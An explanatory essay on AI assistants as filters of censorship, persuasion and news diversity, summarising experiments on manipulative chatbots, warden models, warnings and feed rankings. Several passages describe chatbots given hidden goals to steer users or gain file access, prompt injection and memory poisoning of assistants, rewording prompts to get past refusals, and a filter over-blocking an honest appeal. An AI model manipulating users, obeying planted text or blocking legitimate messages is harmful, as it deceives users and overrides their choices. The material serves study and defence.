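Governments can command internet providers more easily than assistant providers, because internet providers have cables and staff in the country. A foreign app store owner may also follow orders to protect its sales there. In 2017 Apple removed apps for getting round the Great Firewall from its Chinese store to comply with local rules. An assistant provider may have neither staff nor sales in a country. If the government can't compel such a company, it can still order internet providers to block it,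 as China did with ChatGPT from February 2023. So a state that wants to control assistants generally needs control of the network first.

Assistants differ most from older censorship tools in how precisely and quietly they can omit something. China used to block individual pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia, then blocked the whole edition in 2015. Because of encryption, an internet provider now usually can't see which page someone is reading, so it has to block the entire site or nothing. Suppose Ana's government wants to prevent a protest over the cut to the number 14 bus, and she asks her assistant what she can do about the cut. The assistant explains how to object by 3 May but leaves out Saturday's demonstration. Because the answer is correct and useful, she has no reason to look further.

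Researchers can find traces of such control by sending thousands of questions to a model and comparing the answers, as Liu and colleagues did. But they point out that anyone can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user sees a refusal. Pan and Xu tested models through developer interfaces, whose answers may differ from those in the apps. In manual tests, they found that Ernie Bot sometimes erased an entire conversation after a sensitive question.

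The assistant's provider can also learn from Ana's question about the bus that she is unhappy and might act. If she had used the council's website instead, her internet provider would have seen only that she visited it. Whether her government could read the question depends on the law and on what the assistant's provider stores. Liu and colleagues argue that broad refusals deprive an authoritarian government of useful information, because rulers learn from criticism what people are angry about. That seems only partly right, since a provider can record a question even if its model refuses to answer, and the government loses the information only when people stop asking.

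### Ways around a controlled assistant

Foreign assistants are a good alternative for facts, at least where people can access them. American models refused almost none of Pan and Xu's questions. They are less reliable for political activity, since they refused 23% of Liu and colleagues' requests about China but almost none of the same requests about other places. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* also found that models' willingness to produce political criticism varied by jurisdiction.

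State media can also influence foreign models through the models' training data. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which several GPT and Claude models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. This suggests that the models were trained on the material, but not that their answers favor its views. A person who switches to a foreign assistant also depends on a company that another government can pressure.

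A model on Ana's own computer would keep her questions private, but many of the best ones she could download are Chinese and may carry the same restrictions. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies building on Chinese models could unintentionally spread censorship. The model would also need recent sources to tell her about Saturday's demonstration, and the government may be blocking them.

Crude censorship could backfire if users notice refusals and look elsewhere. However, Pan and Xu point out that people who ask about a sensitive subject often know about it already and are just testing the system. Those who want to learn something are less likely to recognise a false or incomplete answer. A student who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo, for example, may believe an answer that calls him a Japanese scientist.

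Assistants can also help people get round censorship. One that runs abroad can translate a foreign article or summarise a page that a user's internet provider blocks. Models that refuse political requests often do so inconsistently. Liu and colleagues found that rewording a request frequently got a model to help after it had first refused.

These routes all take effort. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that censorship can work just by making information harder to get, because most people won't go to much trouble for it even if they could get it. A determined activist may find three ways to learn about the demonstration, but Ana has never heard of it, so she wouldn't know to look for it.

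## Whether filtering agents can keep up with AI persuaders

Companies and governments that control an assistant can influence its user through it, but scammers, campaigners and salespeople usually have to get a message past it first. Language models help these outsiders write convincing messages and sustain long conversations, but also help assistants recognise attempts to influence the user. Even a perfectly loyal assistant can protect Ana, the tenant in the earlier examples, only if it keeps up with the outsiders.

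### How persuasive AI is

In 2025, in one of the largest experiments so far, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, though both tended to make them less accurate. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on 2,306 American voters before the 2024 election. One arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

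People seem easier to influence on matters where they have no settled opinion. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot told to persuade led 61% of people to a sponsored book. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a national trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% of participants followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. The advice may have been good, so following it isn't evidence of manipulation, but a dishonest chatbot could exploit the same willingness.

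The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at persuading people in experiments. If a model matches a skilled human persuader but costs far less, many more people can afford to use one. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot. A persuader who wants to reach Ana has to get her attention first, and her assistant can prevent the conversation from starting.

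### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent by an attacker. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the defender has a three-to-one advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if their spending grows at the same rate.

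One of their models concerns software flaws. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and repairs D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides always invest equally. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. That number is 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 if each finds nine, and zero if each finds all ten. More investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they are likely to find different flaws, but later helps the defender, because fewer flaws remain undiscovered.

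Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. They left attacks that trick people, such as phishing, to future work, but the conditions are a useful test for them:

| Condition | Software flaws | Messages to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| A full defence at one point stops the attack there | Yes, a repaired flaw is useless | Not yet, since people often give in despite a warning |
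| With enough spending, the defender covers every point | Yes, if the program has few enough flaws | Doubtful, since nobody can list every argument |
| With less spending, gaps remain | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker fails overall only by failing everywhere | Yes | Yes, since one successful scam can do serious harm |

If the defender can never cover every point, persuasion may be more like another of their examples, in which a ship shoots down incoming missiles. Each defensive missile has a chance P of stopping its target, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the ship. With A attacking and D defending missiles, the expected number of hits is:

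hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If attackers send more messages and an assistant increases its checking in proportion, the attackers benefit. An assistant that checks each message once and catches 90% of manipulative ones lets through ten if attackers send 100. If they send 1,000 and the assistant does ten times as much checking, 100 get through. To keep the number at ten, the assistant would have to check each message twice, and the second check would have to catch 90% of the manipulative messages the first one missed.

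Unlike the ship, an assistant can defend Ana by limiting how much she sees. If she reads ten items a day, a flood of messages can't put 100 manipulative ones in front of her. But manipulative messages could still fill all ten places if the assistant mistook them for important ones.

### When persuasion pays

Most attackers care about profit rather than the number of messages that get through. Suppose each attempt costs c, a share q passes the filter, a share s of those succeed, and each success is worth g to the attacker. Then:

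profit per attempt = q × s × g − c

The attacker breaks even when q = c / (s × g). The table compares an invented mass campaign with a targeted one in which the attacker researches each person and holds a long conversation.

| | Mass campaign | Targeted campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | 1p | £20 |
| Success rate after passing the filter | 0.1% | 2% |
| Gain per success | £50 | £50,000 |
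| Profit per attempt if 50% pass | 1.5p | £480 |
| Profit per attempt if 10% pass | −0.5p | £80 |
| Profit per attempt if 1% pass | −0.95p | −£10 |
| Share that must pass to break even | 20% | 2% |

A filter that blocks 90% of attempts turns the mass campaign's profit of £15,000 per million messages into a loss of £5,000, so the campaign stops. The targeted campaign remains profitable despite the same filter. Better filtering may therefore protect Ana quite well while attackers concentrate on people who can approve large payments, such as finance directors.

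Cheaper AI helps the persuaders. If the cost of an attempt falls by nine-tenths, the mass campaign breaks even when only 2% of messages pass and the targeted one when 0.2% do, so the filter that used to stop the mass campaign no longer does. The model suits scams better than politics, because a government trying to influence a foreign election may be willing to lose money on every message.

### A third party that watches the conversation

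*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second AI model can protect people while they talk to a manipulative one. The "warden" reads the conversation and, after each message from the other AI, either stays silent or sends the user a private note. It can't block anything or see the other model's hidden reasoning.

The researchers recruited 120 people online, and each had four conversations with an AI system about a decision. In two of them, chosen at random, the system had a hidden goal:

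- **Hiring:** get the user to choose the weaker of two candidates
- **File access:** get permission to read and change the user's whole home folder, although the task was only to build a website
- **Business pitch:** get the user to back a risky plan when the data favoured a safer one
- **Investment:** get the user to choose a worse fund that paid the broker a high fee

In the other two conversations, the system gave honest help. Some participants had a warden throughout and others never had one. The manipulator was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

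The manipulator succeeded in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one. The success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the business pitch. It also fell by 19 points in the hiring task, but that drop was not statistically significant.

The warden also made honest help less effective. The share of users who made the right decision with an honest system fell by 8.6 points on average. In the hiring task, the warden often treated an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it warned one user that the adviser was "consistently emphasizing Anchor", which was the best fund. Some of the other false alarms did little damage, because users who refused access to a folder usually offered to send the specific files instead.

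In the cost model, the warden resembles a filter that lets through 46% of attempts, since the manipulator kept 30.4 of every 65.4 successes. That would cut the mass campaign's profit from 4p to 1.3p per message, so the campaign would still be profitable. The warden may reduce manipulation by more than this, because some people would have made the wrong choice without any pressure, which no warden can prevent.

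Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, with AI models playing the users in 14 situations. A warden reduced the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it reduced the success rate of honest systems by 14.8 percentage points. The manipulator's success rate fell to 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and to 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Spotting manipulation may therefore take less ability than carrying it out, which would help people who run a small model at home.

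In a smaller set of simulations, the manipulators' success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it only reported a risk. These results are weaker evidence than the trial with people, because the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real users did.

Attackers could do better than this manipulator. Its published instructions don't mention a warden, so it had no reason to disguise its tactics. Knowing the user's personality and experience didn't significantly help it. But the estimated effect ranged from 19 points worse in one task to 20 points better in another, so the trial was too small to show that personalisation doesn't work.

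### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared ways of warning people about manipulation by a chatbot. They asked 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris with a chatbot and then research a presentation about social media. The chatbot used ten planned manipulations, two of each of five kinds: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, bringing up subjects the user hadn't raised and encouraging risky behaviour.

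A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked each of the chatbot's messages. For participants who received live warnings, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the model detected manipulation, named the suspected kind and asked a question about it. Each version had 30 participants:

| Version | Followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand on the five kinds | 60.0% |
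| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Live warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that the user had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no help. The researchers had expected the written answer to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced their reliance on AI in some other tasks. But the written answer added no detectable benefit. The 9-point gap between the two kinds of warning was not significant either, so the trial doesn't show that writing did harm.

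In one clear case, the chatbot praised a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than a nearby alternative. Half the participants without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings. Other choices were less clear-cut, since the chatbot's "risky" suggestions included eating rich food on holiday, which many people would do anyway.

Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a planned manipulation. The dismissible warnings changed what people chose but didn't significantly increase flagging or people's later awareness of manipulation. Flattery was particularly effective, with 77% following the suggestions that came with it and only 4% flagging it. A warning can therefore help people who don't fully understand what is wrong, but they may also reject good advice after a false alarm, as some did in the warden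 trial.

### False alarms in ordinary use

The agent raised false alarms fairly often. In the version with dismissible warnings, it missed only 1.3 of the 10 planned manipulations on average, but raised about four alarms during the 18 neutral messages. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found manipulation in only 2% of neutral messages, so most of these alarms were probably false.

In the trial, about two-thirds of the warnings were still right, because more than a third of the messages were manipulative. If only 10 of every 1,000 messages Ana receives were manipulative, a detector with the same error rates would catch about nine of them and raise about 224 false alarms. Only one warning in 26 would be right, and she would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, although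 changing a warning's appearance slows this down.

For half its warnings to be right, the detector would have to raise only nine false alarms per 990 honest messages, or about 1%, while still catching nine manipulative ones. Newer models may well achieve that. An assistant could also save its warnings for messages that ask for money, passwords or a commitment, where a missed scam could cost Ana her savings and a false alarm would take only a few seconds of her time.

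### Advantages of the filter

An assistant that handles all of Ana's messages can notice things she wouldn't. If people claiming to be from a bank, a courier company and the police contact her through different apps on the same day, it can compare their stories. It can also check a sender's claims before she reads them, and it doesn't become less careful late at night. Participants in both trials read every manipulative message in full, so an assistant that intervenes earlier might protect people better than a warden.

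An assistant can also slow a conversation down. Many scams depend on urgency. A rule that Ana never sends more than £200 to a new recipient on the same day would defeat some of them, however well the scammer writes, and the assistant wouldn't need to detect manipulation to apply it.

An assistant can also rewrite manipulative text. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which one model identifies persuasion techniques and another rewrites the text to remove them while keeping all the information. They used software to measure how rewriting changed features such as emotion and moral language, so their results don't show whether rewriting protects human readers. Rewriting also gives the assistant more power over framing. It could turn a frightening email about a user's rent into a calm one and leave the user less worried than they ought to be.

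### Advantages of the attacker

Attackers can choose when to act, while a filtering agent has to work every day. For example, a fake message from a landlord is more convincing in the week the rent goes up, and an attacker can wait for that week. Attackers can also bypass the filter by phoning the person it protects or knocking on their door.

Persuaders can also test their messages against a filter before sending them. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the manipulative drafts a model writes. An attacker who has the same assistant can test 100 drafts in private, expect about five to pass, and send only those to a million people. The filter's success rate on ordinary manipulation is then a poor guide to how well it will do against this attacker. Personal filters make such testing less reliable, because a draft that passes on a test account may fail on a real user's account, where the assistant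 has personal details such as who the user's landlord is. Providers could also watch for accounts that submit hundreds of similar drafts.

Arguments that are true but selective are harder still to catch. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, points out that people can manipulate others with authentic material, for instance by releasing a real document selectively or presenting a minor error as a scandal. Language models make it easy to put the same argument in thousands of different words, so a filter can't rely on spotting copies. Scala proposes examining whole campaigns, including the accounts, timing and targets behind them. An assistant that sees only Ana's messages would miss most of that evidence. A provider could see more of it by pooling messages from many users, but it would then learn a great deal about all of them.

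Volkova and colleagues tested how well models detect 23 persuasion techniques. The models easily detected appeals to fear and authority, but did badly on red herrings, which distract from the subject, and on attacks on someone's reputation. Several scored below 0.20 on these, on a scale where 1 means finding every case without a false alarm. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and small open ones, so current assistants may do better. Still, red herrings are inherently harder to recognise, because the reader has to know what the argument should have been about.

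### Can a loyal assistant copy the attacker's strategy?

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a more general contest between people and AI systems that don't share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one. If the assumption holds and humans control 99% of resources, hostile systems with the other 1% shouldn't end up with much more than 1% of the influence. The humans would need AI systems that are on their side and as capable as the hostile ones.

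Persuasion is a difficult case for this assumption. If a hostile system finds a new way to make money, Ana's assistant can copy it for her. But if the system finds a way to manipulate her, copying it would mean manipulating her first, which would defeat the purpose of a loyal assistant. The assistant could manipulate other people on her behalf, but that wouldn't protect her judgement. A persuader can use any method that works, including those a loyal assistant must avoid because they would leave Ana less able to think for herself.

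In a related objection in the comments, the writer Wei Dai argued that an assistant that respects its user's short-term wishes will also defer to her mistakes, which hostile systems will exploit. Suppose Ana trusts an online "investment adviser" and tells her assistant to stop interfering. If the assistant obeys, the adviser can exploit her, but if it refuses, she no longer controls it.

Christiano replied that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, including a preference to be well informed. On that view, Ana's assistant should keep warning her, because she would want it to if she understood the situation. But then the assistant has to predict what she would want, which brings back the danger of a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. Ana could avoid part of this problem by deciding, while nobody is pressing her, which of her later instructions the assistant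 should question or delay.

### Attacks on the assistant itself

An attacker who can't persuade Ana may try to influence her assistant instead. In a prompt injection attack, planted text could make the assistant approve a message it should have blocked. An attacker can also try to plant biased information in the assistant's long-term memory. This may be more useful to the attacker than getting one message through, because the bias can affect every later answer on the subject until someone removes it. If Ana transferred the assistant's stored memories to a new one, the bias would transfer too.

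Seo, Choi and colleagues tested how biased memories affect models' answers in *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper prepared for a 2027 conference. The memories produced the answers the attacker wanted at least 96% of the time with six smaller models and 91% of the time with GPT-5.5. These rates apply to the researchers' test conditions and don't estimate how many users such attacks have affected.

The defence that Seo and colleagues propose detected 82.1% of the planted memories and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. If one memory in 100 were planted, about seven of every eight flagged memories would be harmless. That error rate may be acceptable if the assistant asks Ana to review a short list once a month, but not if it deletes flagged memories automatically.

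A separate checker, such as the warden or the dog, provides some protection because the attacker has to fool two systems. But a checker that reads the same malicious text can fall for the same trick, especially if both systems use the same model. Limits on what the assistant may do, such as the £200 rule, still work after an attacker has fooled the assistant, if the bank enforces them and the assistant can't change them.

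### An honest charity appeal

Suppose a water charity emails Ana a photograph of a six-year-old girl carrying a can of dirty water. The charity writes that the girl may fall ill this month and that £15 would give her family clean water for a year. All of this is true, and the girl is typical of the children the charity helps. Ana's assistant blocks the email because it is emotional.

Wachowiak and colleagues use the common distinction between rational persuasion, which relies on good arguments, and manipulation, which distorts the facts and exploits people's biases and mental shortcuts. The charity's photograph of one child misrepresents nothing, but the charity probably chose it because people tend to give more to one child they can see than to thousands described in statistics. If using a bias is enough to make a message manipulative, then the charity's appeal is manipulative, and so is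 most good journalism. Requiring misrepresentation as well would exclude the appeal, but it would also exclude a salesman who wears people down with true statements until they sign.

Emotion is a poor criterion because it can be an accurate response to the facts. A flood warning ought to frighten people who live by the river, and a reader who feels nothing about a sick child may have understood her situation less well than one who feels sad. A better test is whether the message would still persuade Ana if she knew everything relevant that the sender knows, including why it chose that photograph. Many donors would still give to the charity if they knew about the photograph, but far fewer would if they learned that it had invented a midnight deadline or hidden that most of each donation pays for more fundraising. An assistant can't be sure what Ana would do with full knowledge, but it can check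 whether the deadline is real and how the charity spends its donations.

Existing detectors could easily get this case wrong. The warden's instructions list guilt as a manipulation tactic, and an honest appeal may well make Ana feel guilty. A competitor could send her a calm email that lists three real failures by the charity and omits its 200 successful projects. The models that Volkova and colleagues tested were good at detecting appeals to fear but poor at detecting attacks on reputation, so a filter based on them might block the honest appeal and deliver the misleading email.

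Scala warns that treating every hostile message as a threat will end up turning legitimate political disagreement into a security problem. For example, an angry email about a council's decision to end a bus route may look more manipulative to a filter than the council's polite but selective account.

Rewriting the appeal as "a water charity is asking for £15" would keep Ana from missing it, but would remove the girl, who is part of the charity's message. Delivering the email with a short note would respect both Ana and the charity better. The note could say that the girl's case is typical and give the share of donations that reaches projects. Ana could also tell her assistant to block lies and false deadlines but pass on true messages, however sad they make her. That rule would still let through the calm email about the three failures, so she would need the assistant to look up what the email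 left out.

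## Exposure diversity and serendipity as design goals

Even after an assistant has blocked every scam and false deadline, its user still has far more honest messages than she can read. If the assistant picks only what she usually likes, she may never come across an unfamiliar subject or a good argument against her opinions. Some researchers therefore want filters to aim for variety as well as relevance. They disagree about what should vary, and about whether a filter may show people things they didn't ask for.

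### Varied supply and narrow exposure

In 1999 the media scholar Philip Napoli distinguished source, content and exposure diversity. Source diversity is the variety of organisations that produce material and of their owners. Content diversity is the variety of subjects and viewpoints in what they publish. Exposure diversity is the variety of sources, subjects and viewpoints that a person encounters.

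Suppose Ana, the tenant in the earlier examples, lives in a town covered by 20 outlets, each with a different owner. Together, the outlets publish every opinion about the end of the number 14 bus, so source and content diversity are high. But if her assistant takes all its stories from one paper that supports the council, her exposure is still narrow. People also narrow their own exposure, as the browsing study described earlier showed.

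Governments have mostly tried to promote media diversity through the supply of news. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) describes a British debate on whether policy should also address what people consume. In 2012 the regulator Ofcom wrote that in a plural media system, most people would use several news sources. A 2013 House of Lords report responded that policy could take consumption into account, but that the government should intervene only in supply. This limit keeps the government from telling people what to read, but it also means that policy does little for Ana if her assistant ignores 19 of the 20 outlets.

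### Three standards of diversity

Helberger and colleagues argue that nobody can define diverse exposure without first saying what it is for. They describe three standards, each based on a different view of democracy. The middle column shows how they apply to Ana's bus.

| What matters most | What the assistant might show Ana | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | Whatever she wants, plus a clear view of her other options | She is satisfied, knows her options and uses the settings |
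| Public deliberation | The best arguments of the council, the bus company and the passengers | People engage with opposing views and sometimes change their minds |
| Challenge to settled views | Night cleaners who depend on the bus and whom nobody consulted | Minority voices become visible and more people take part in politics |

A briefing can meet one standard and fail another. Ten housing stories may be right for someone who wants only housing news and knows what she is missing, but they don't help public debate about buses. A fair summary of the arguments between the council's two main parties would help that debate. If both parties had overlooked the cleaners, though, the summary would fail the last standard, which also requires deliberate bias towards people who seldom get a hearing.

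Helberger and colleagues don't favour a single goal. They expect commercial services to support autonomy and some deliberation, because users like both, and suggest that public broadcasters provide more of the content that challenges users' views. This division works if people visit the broadcaster. In a fully filtered environment, Ana would see its programmes only through her assistant, so the assistant would need its own standard for diversity.

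### Serendipity and randomness

Researchers who study recommender systems usually call an item serendipitous if it is relevant, new and unexpected to the user. The story about Ana's council's near-bankruptcy would qualify, since the cuts will affect her and she never reads about council finance. Another report on rising rents would be relevant and new, but she would expect it. A story about the Brazilian coffee harvest would surprise her but probably be irrelevant to her.

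Random selection guarantees only the surprise in serendipity. Helberger (2011), in *Diversity by Design*, lists "random exposure", or serendipity, among four aims of diversity policy, treating the two as the same. Suppose that five of Ana's 200 daily headlines would be serendipitous. An assistant that added one of the 200 at random each day would find a serendipitous one every 40 days on average, or about nine a year. If it could first narrow the 200 down to 20 that included four of the five, and then pick at random, it would find about 73 a year.

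To do that, it would have to predict what Ana would value outside her habits, and her history reveals least about that. Her reactions to random picks can reveal interests that her history doesn't show, and a provider can't use a truly random pick to promote its partners. An assistant could reasonably mix a few random picks with its own guesses.

### Measuring diversity

A common measure is Shannon entropy. If a share pᵢ of the items falls into category i, the entropy in bits is:

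H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Suppose Ana reads ten articles, each for or against ending the bus service. If they split 5–5, the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the maximum for two categories. If they split 9–1, it is about 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

Entropy in bits (H) is hard to interpret, so some researchers convert it into an effective number of categories, 2^H. This is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy.

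| Ten articles | Entropy | Effective number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| All on one side | 0 bits | 1 |
| Split 9–1 | 0.47 bits | 1.4 |
| Split 5–5 | 1 bit | 2 |
| Two for each of five positions | 2.32 bits | 5 |

The result depends on the categories used. Suppose the ten articles come from ten outlets and all argue that the bus service must end because fewer people use it. Their entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten articles, when they are categorized by outlet, but zero when they are categorized by argument.

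Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, reduce this problem by splitting AI answers into individual claims and grouping those that mean the same thing before calculating the effective number. Other researchers use software that measures how far apart texts are in meaning, but a new framing can increase this distance even when the opinion is the same. In *More Is Not More* (2026), a distance measure showed a small gain in the diversity of AI-simulated opinions, but human raters did not detect it. The raters may have missed it because they were told not to count biographical details as new viewpoints.

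A single scale from "against" to "for" also hides differences in people's reasons. One person may oppose hunting because animals suffer and another because he distrusts hunters, yet both can get the same score.

Entropy has another flaw, which is that it always favours equal shares. If nine of ten studies agree, a 5–5 split between the two sides misrepresents the evidence. The alternative is to compare a list with a chosen target. A simple version adds up the gaps between the actual shares p and the target shares q, and halves the total:

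distance = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A list of ten articles split 9–1 has a distance of 0.4 from a 5–5 target, so four of the articles would have to change to match it. The same list has a distance of zero from a 9–1 target.

*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures of diversity based on what a democracy needs. Later work expressed them as comparisons, using more complicated formulas. In *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), "representation" compares a user's recommendation list with everything available, "alternative voices" compares it with the user's own history, and "fragmentation" compares it with other users' lists. Scores run from 0 to 1, and neither extreme is inherently good. High fragmentation might mean that assistants serve individual needs well or that neighbours no longer hear the same news.

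Someone still has to choose what to aim for. For AI answers, researchers often use a list of viewpoints that people hold or consider defensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. Aiming for neutrality instead doesn't avoid this choice. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites earlier research in which models covering more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

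### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of alternative feeds. It randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to their normal feeds or to one of five new rankings, three of which came from a competition. A browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election.

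The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, and how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and asterisks mark those significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience on the platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
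| Uprank bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and the like | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
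| Add news | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The overall effect is tiny. It includes a fall of about 1.5 points in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, which averaged around 40 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this fall to undoing two and a half years of rising polarisation, but on its own it was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, so one result at the 5% level could easily be luck. All five rankings had effects in the same direction, but this is weaker support than it seems because they were all compared with the same control group. The differences between the rankings are also too small to show which works best.

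Some limits of the experiment probably made the effects smaller. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for a few thousand users. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though dropout was similar across the groups.

The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. The knowledge result matters most for assistants. Even "Add news", which could fill up to 15% of a feed with reliable journalism, did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The margin of error makes a gain above about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. But each test had only five headlines, and someone might learn about their local council without doing better on national news.

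Participants also reported worse experiences on the platforms. The index behind this finding covers good experiences, such as learning something useful, as well as bad ones, although the study's summary mentions only negative experiences. Most of the decline came from "Challenging stereotypes" and "Add news". Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. "Diverse approval" also replaced posts with ones from such accounts, but without a detectable decline, so people may have disliked bad news and opinions that contradicted their own. Participants still kept using the platforms, with time on Facebook falling by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32.

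### Other experiments with feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the amount of hostility in people's feeds instead of the variety. A language model identified posts on X that expressed contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. For a week in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more for others. People who saw fewer felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than a control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. About 74% noticed no effect on their experience.

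Exposure to opposing views has had less consistent effects. Stray and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ro'ee Levy in which subscribing to news outlets from the other side reduced polarisation by about one point. In a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, Republicans who spent a month following an account that reposted liberal messages became more conservative. In the Facebook experiment described earlier, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced like-minded content, and attitudes did not measurably change.

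Adding opposing views therefore doesn't reliably make people like each other more. The tone of a post may matter as much as which side it comes from. An assistant showing Ana the case for ending the bus would do better to choose a calm explanation of the costs than a councillor's attack on the protesters.

### Diversity in AI answers

Wright and colleagues asked 27 AI systems about 155 topics in many ways and extracted 70 million claims from the answers. Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, and letting a model search the web increased variety. But every system's answers were less varied than the top 40 Google results on the same topic. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the gap may since have narrowed. The study also compared the claims available to people rather than the claims they read. Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages, and someone who usually opens only the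 first result might encounter more claims in an AI answer.

The questions people ask also affect which views they see. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 people researched a disputed topic, such as universal health care, using either ordinary search or a chatbot. Both tools drew on the same balanced collection of documents, but chatbot users asked more one-sided questions. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made this worse. These chatbots used 2023 technology, but a current assistant that answers exactly what it is asked could have the same effect. For example, if Ana asks why ending the bus is a mistake, an accurate answer may give only one side.

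A system that shows people a wider range of views may not help them understand those views better. In *How Different, or Different How?*, Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026) had 63 people discuss five opinions about hunting with a dialogue system. For half of them, the system chose opinions using a single for-or-against score. For the rest, it used separate positions on five aspects of hunting. The five-aspect method covered an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible positions, compared with 11.0 for the single score.

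Afterwards, participants tried to recall the position expressed in one of the opinions on each aspect. They got 49% right with the finer method and 44% with the single score, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The difference was not significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. People made the most mistakes on aspects where they or the other person had taken no position, rather than where the two disagreed. An assistant might therefore help by telling Ana which aspects a writer has taken no position on, as well as where the two differ.

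### The paternalism objection

Stray and colleagues' results suggest that more varied or constructive feeds may benefit society a little but be slightly less pleasant to use. This trade-off is awkward for a loyal assistant, which puts its user's interests ahead of those of third parties, including society. If Ana's assistant secretly added stories to make her a better citizen, it would be disloyal in the same sense as one that secretly added advertising, even though the motive would be better.

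It would also be paternalistic, because someone else would be deciding what is good for Ana to read. Helberger and colleagues reply that autonomy requires good options as well as freedom from interference, and Ana can't choose to read about her council's finances if she doesn't know there is anything to read. This argument is convincing if she has expressed no preference, but it fails if she has said "no bad news about the council", understands what she will miss and still means it.

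The case for variety doesn't rest only on Ana's own interests. Lazar and colleagues point out that people can hold values for society that their individual clicks don't reveal. Ana may find council finance dull and still want to live in a town where enough residents follow it to catch a bad decision. Her assistant could explain this and let her decide whether to do her share of the reading.

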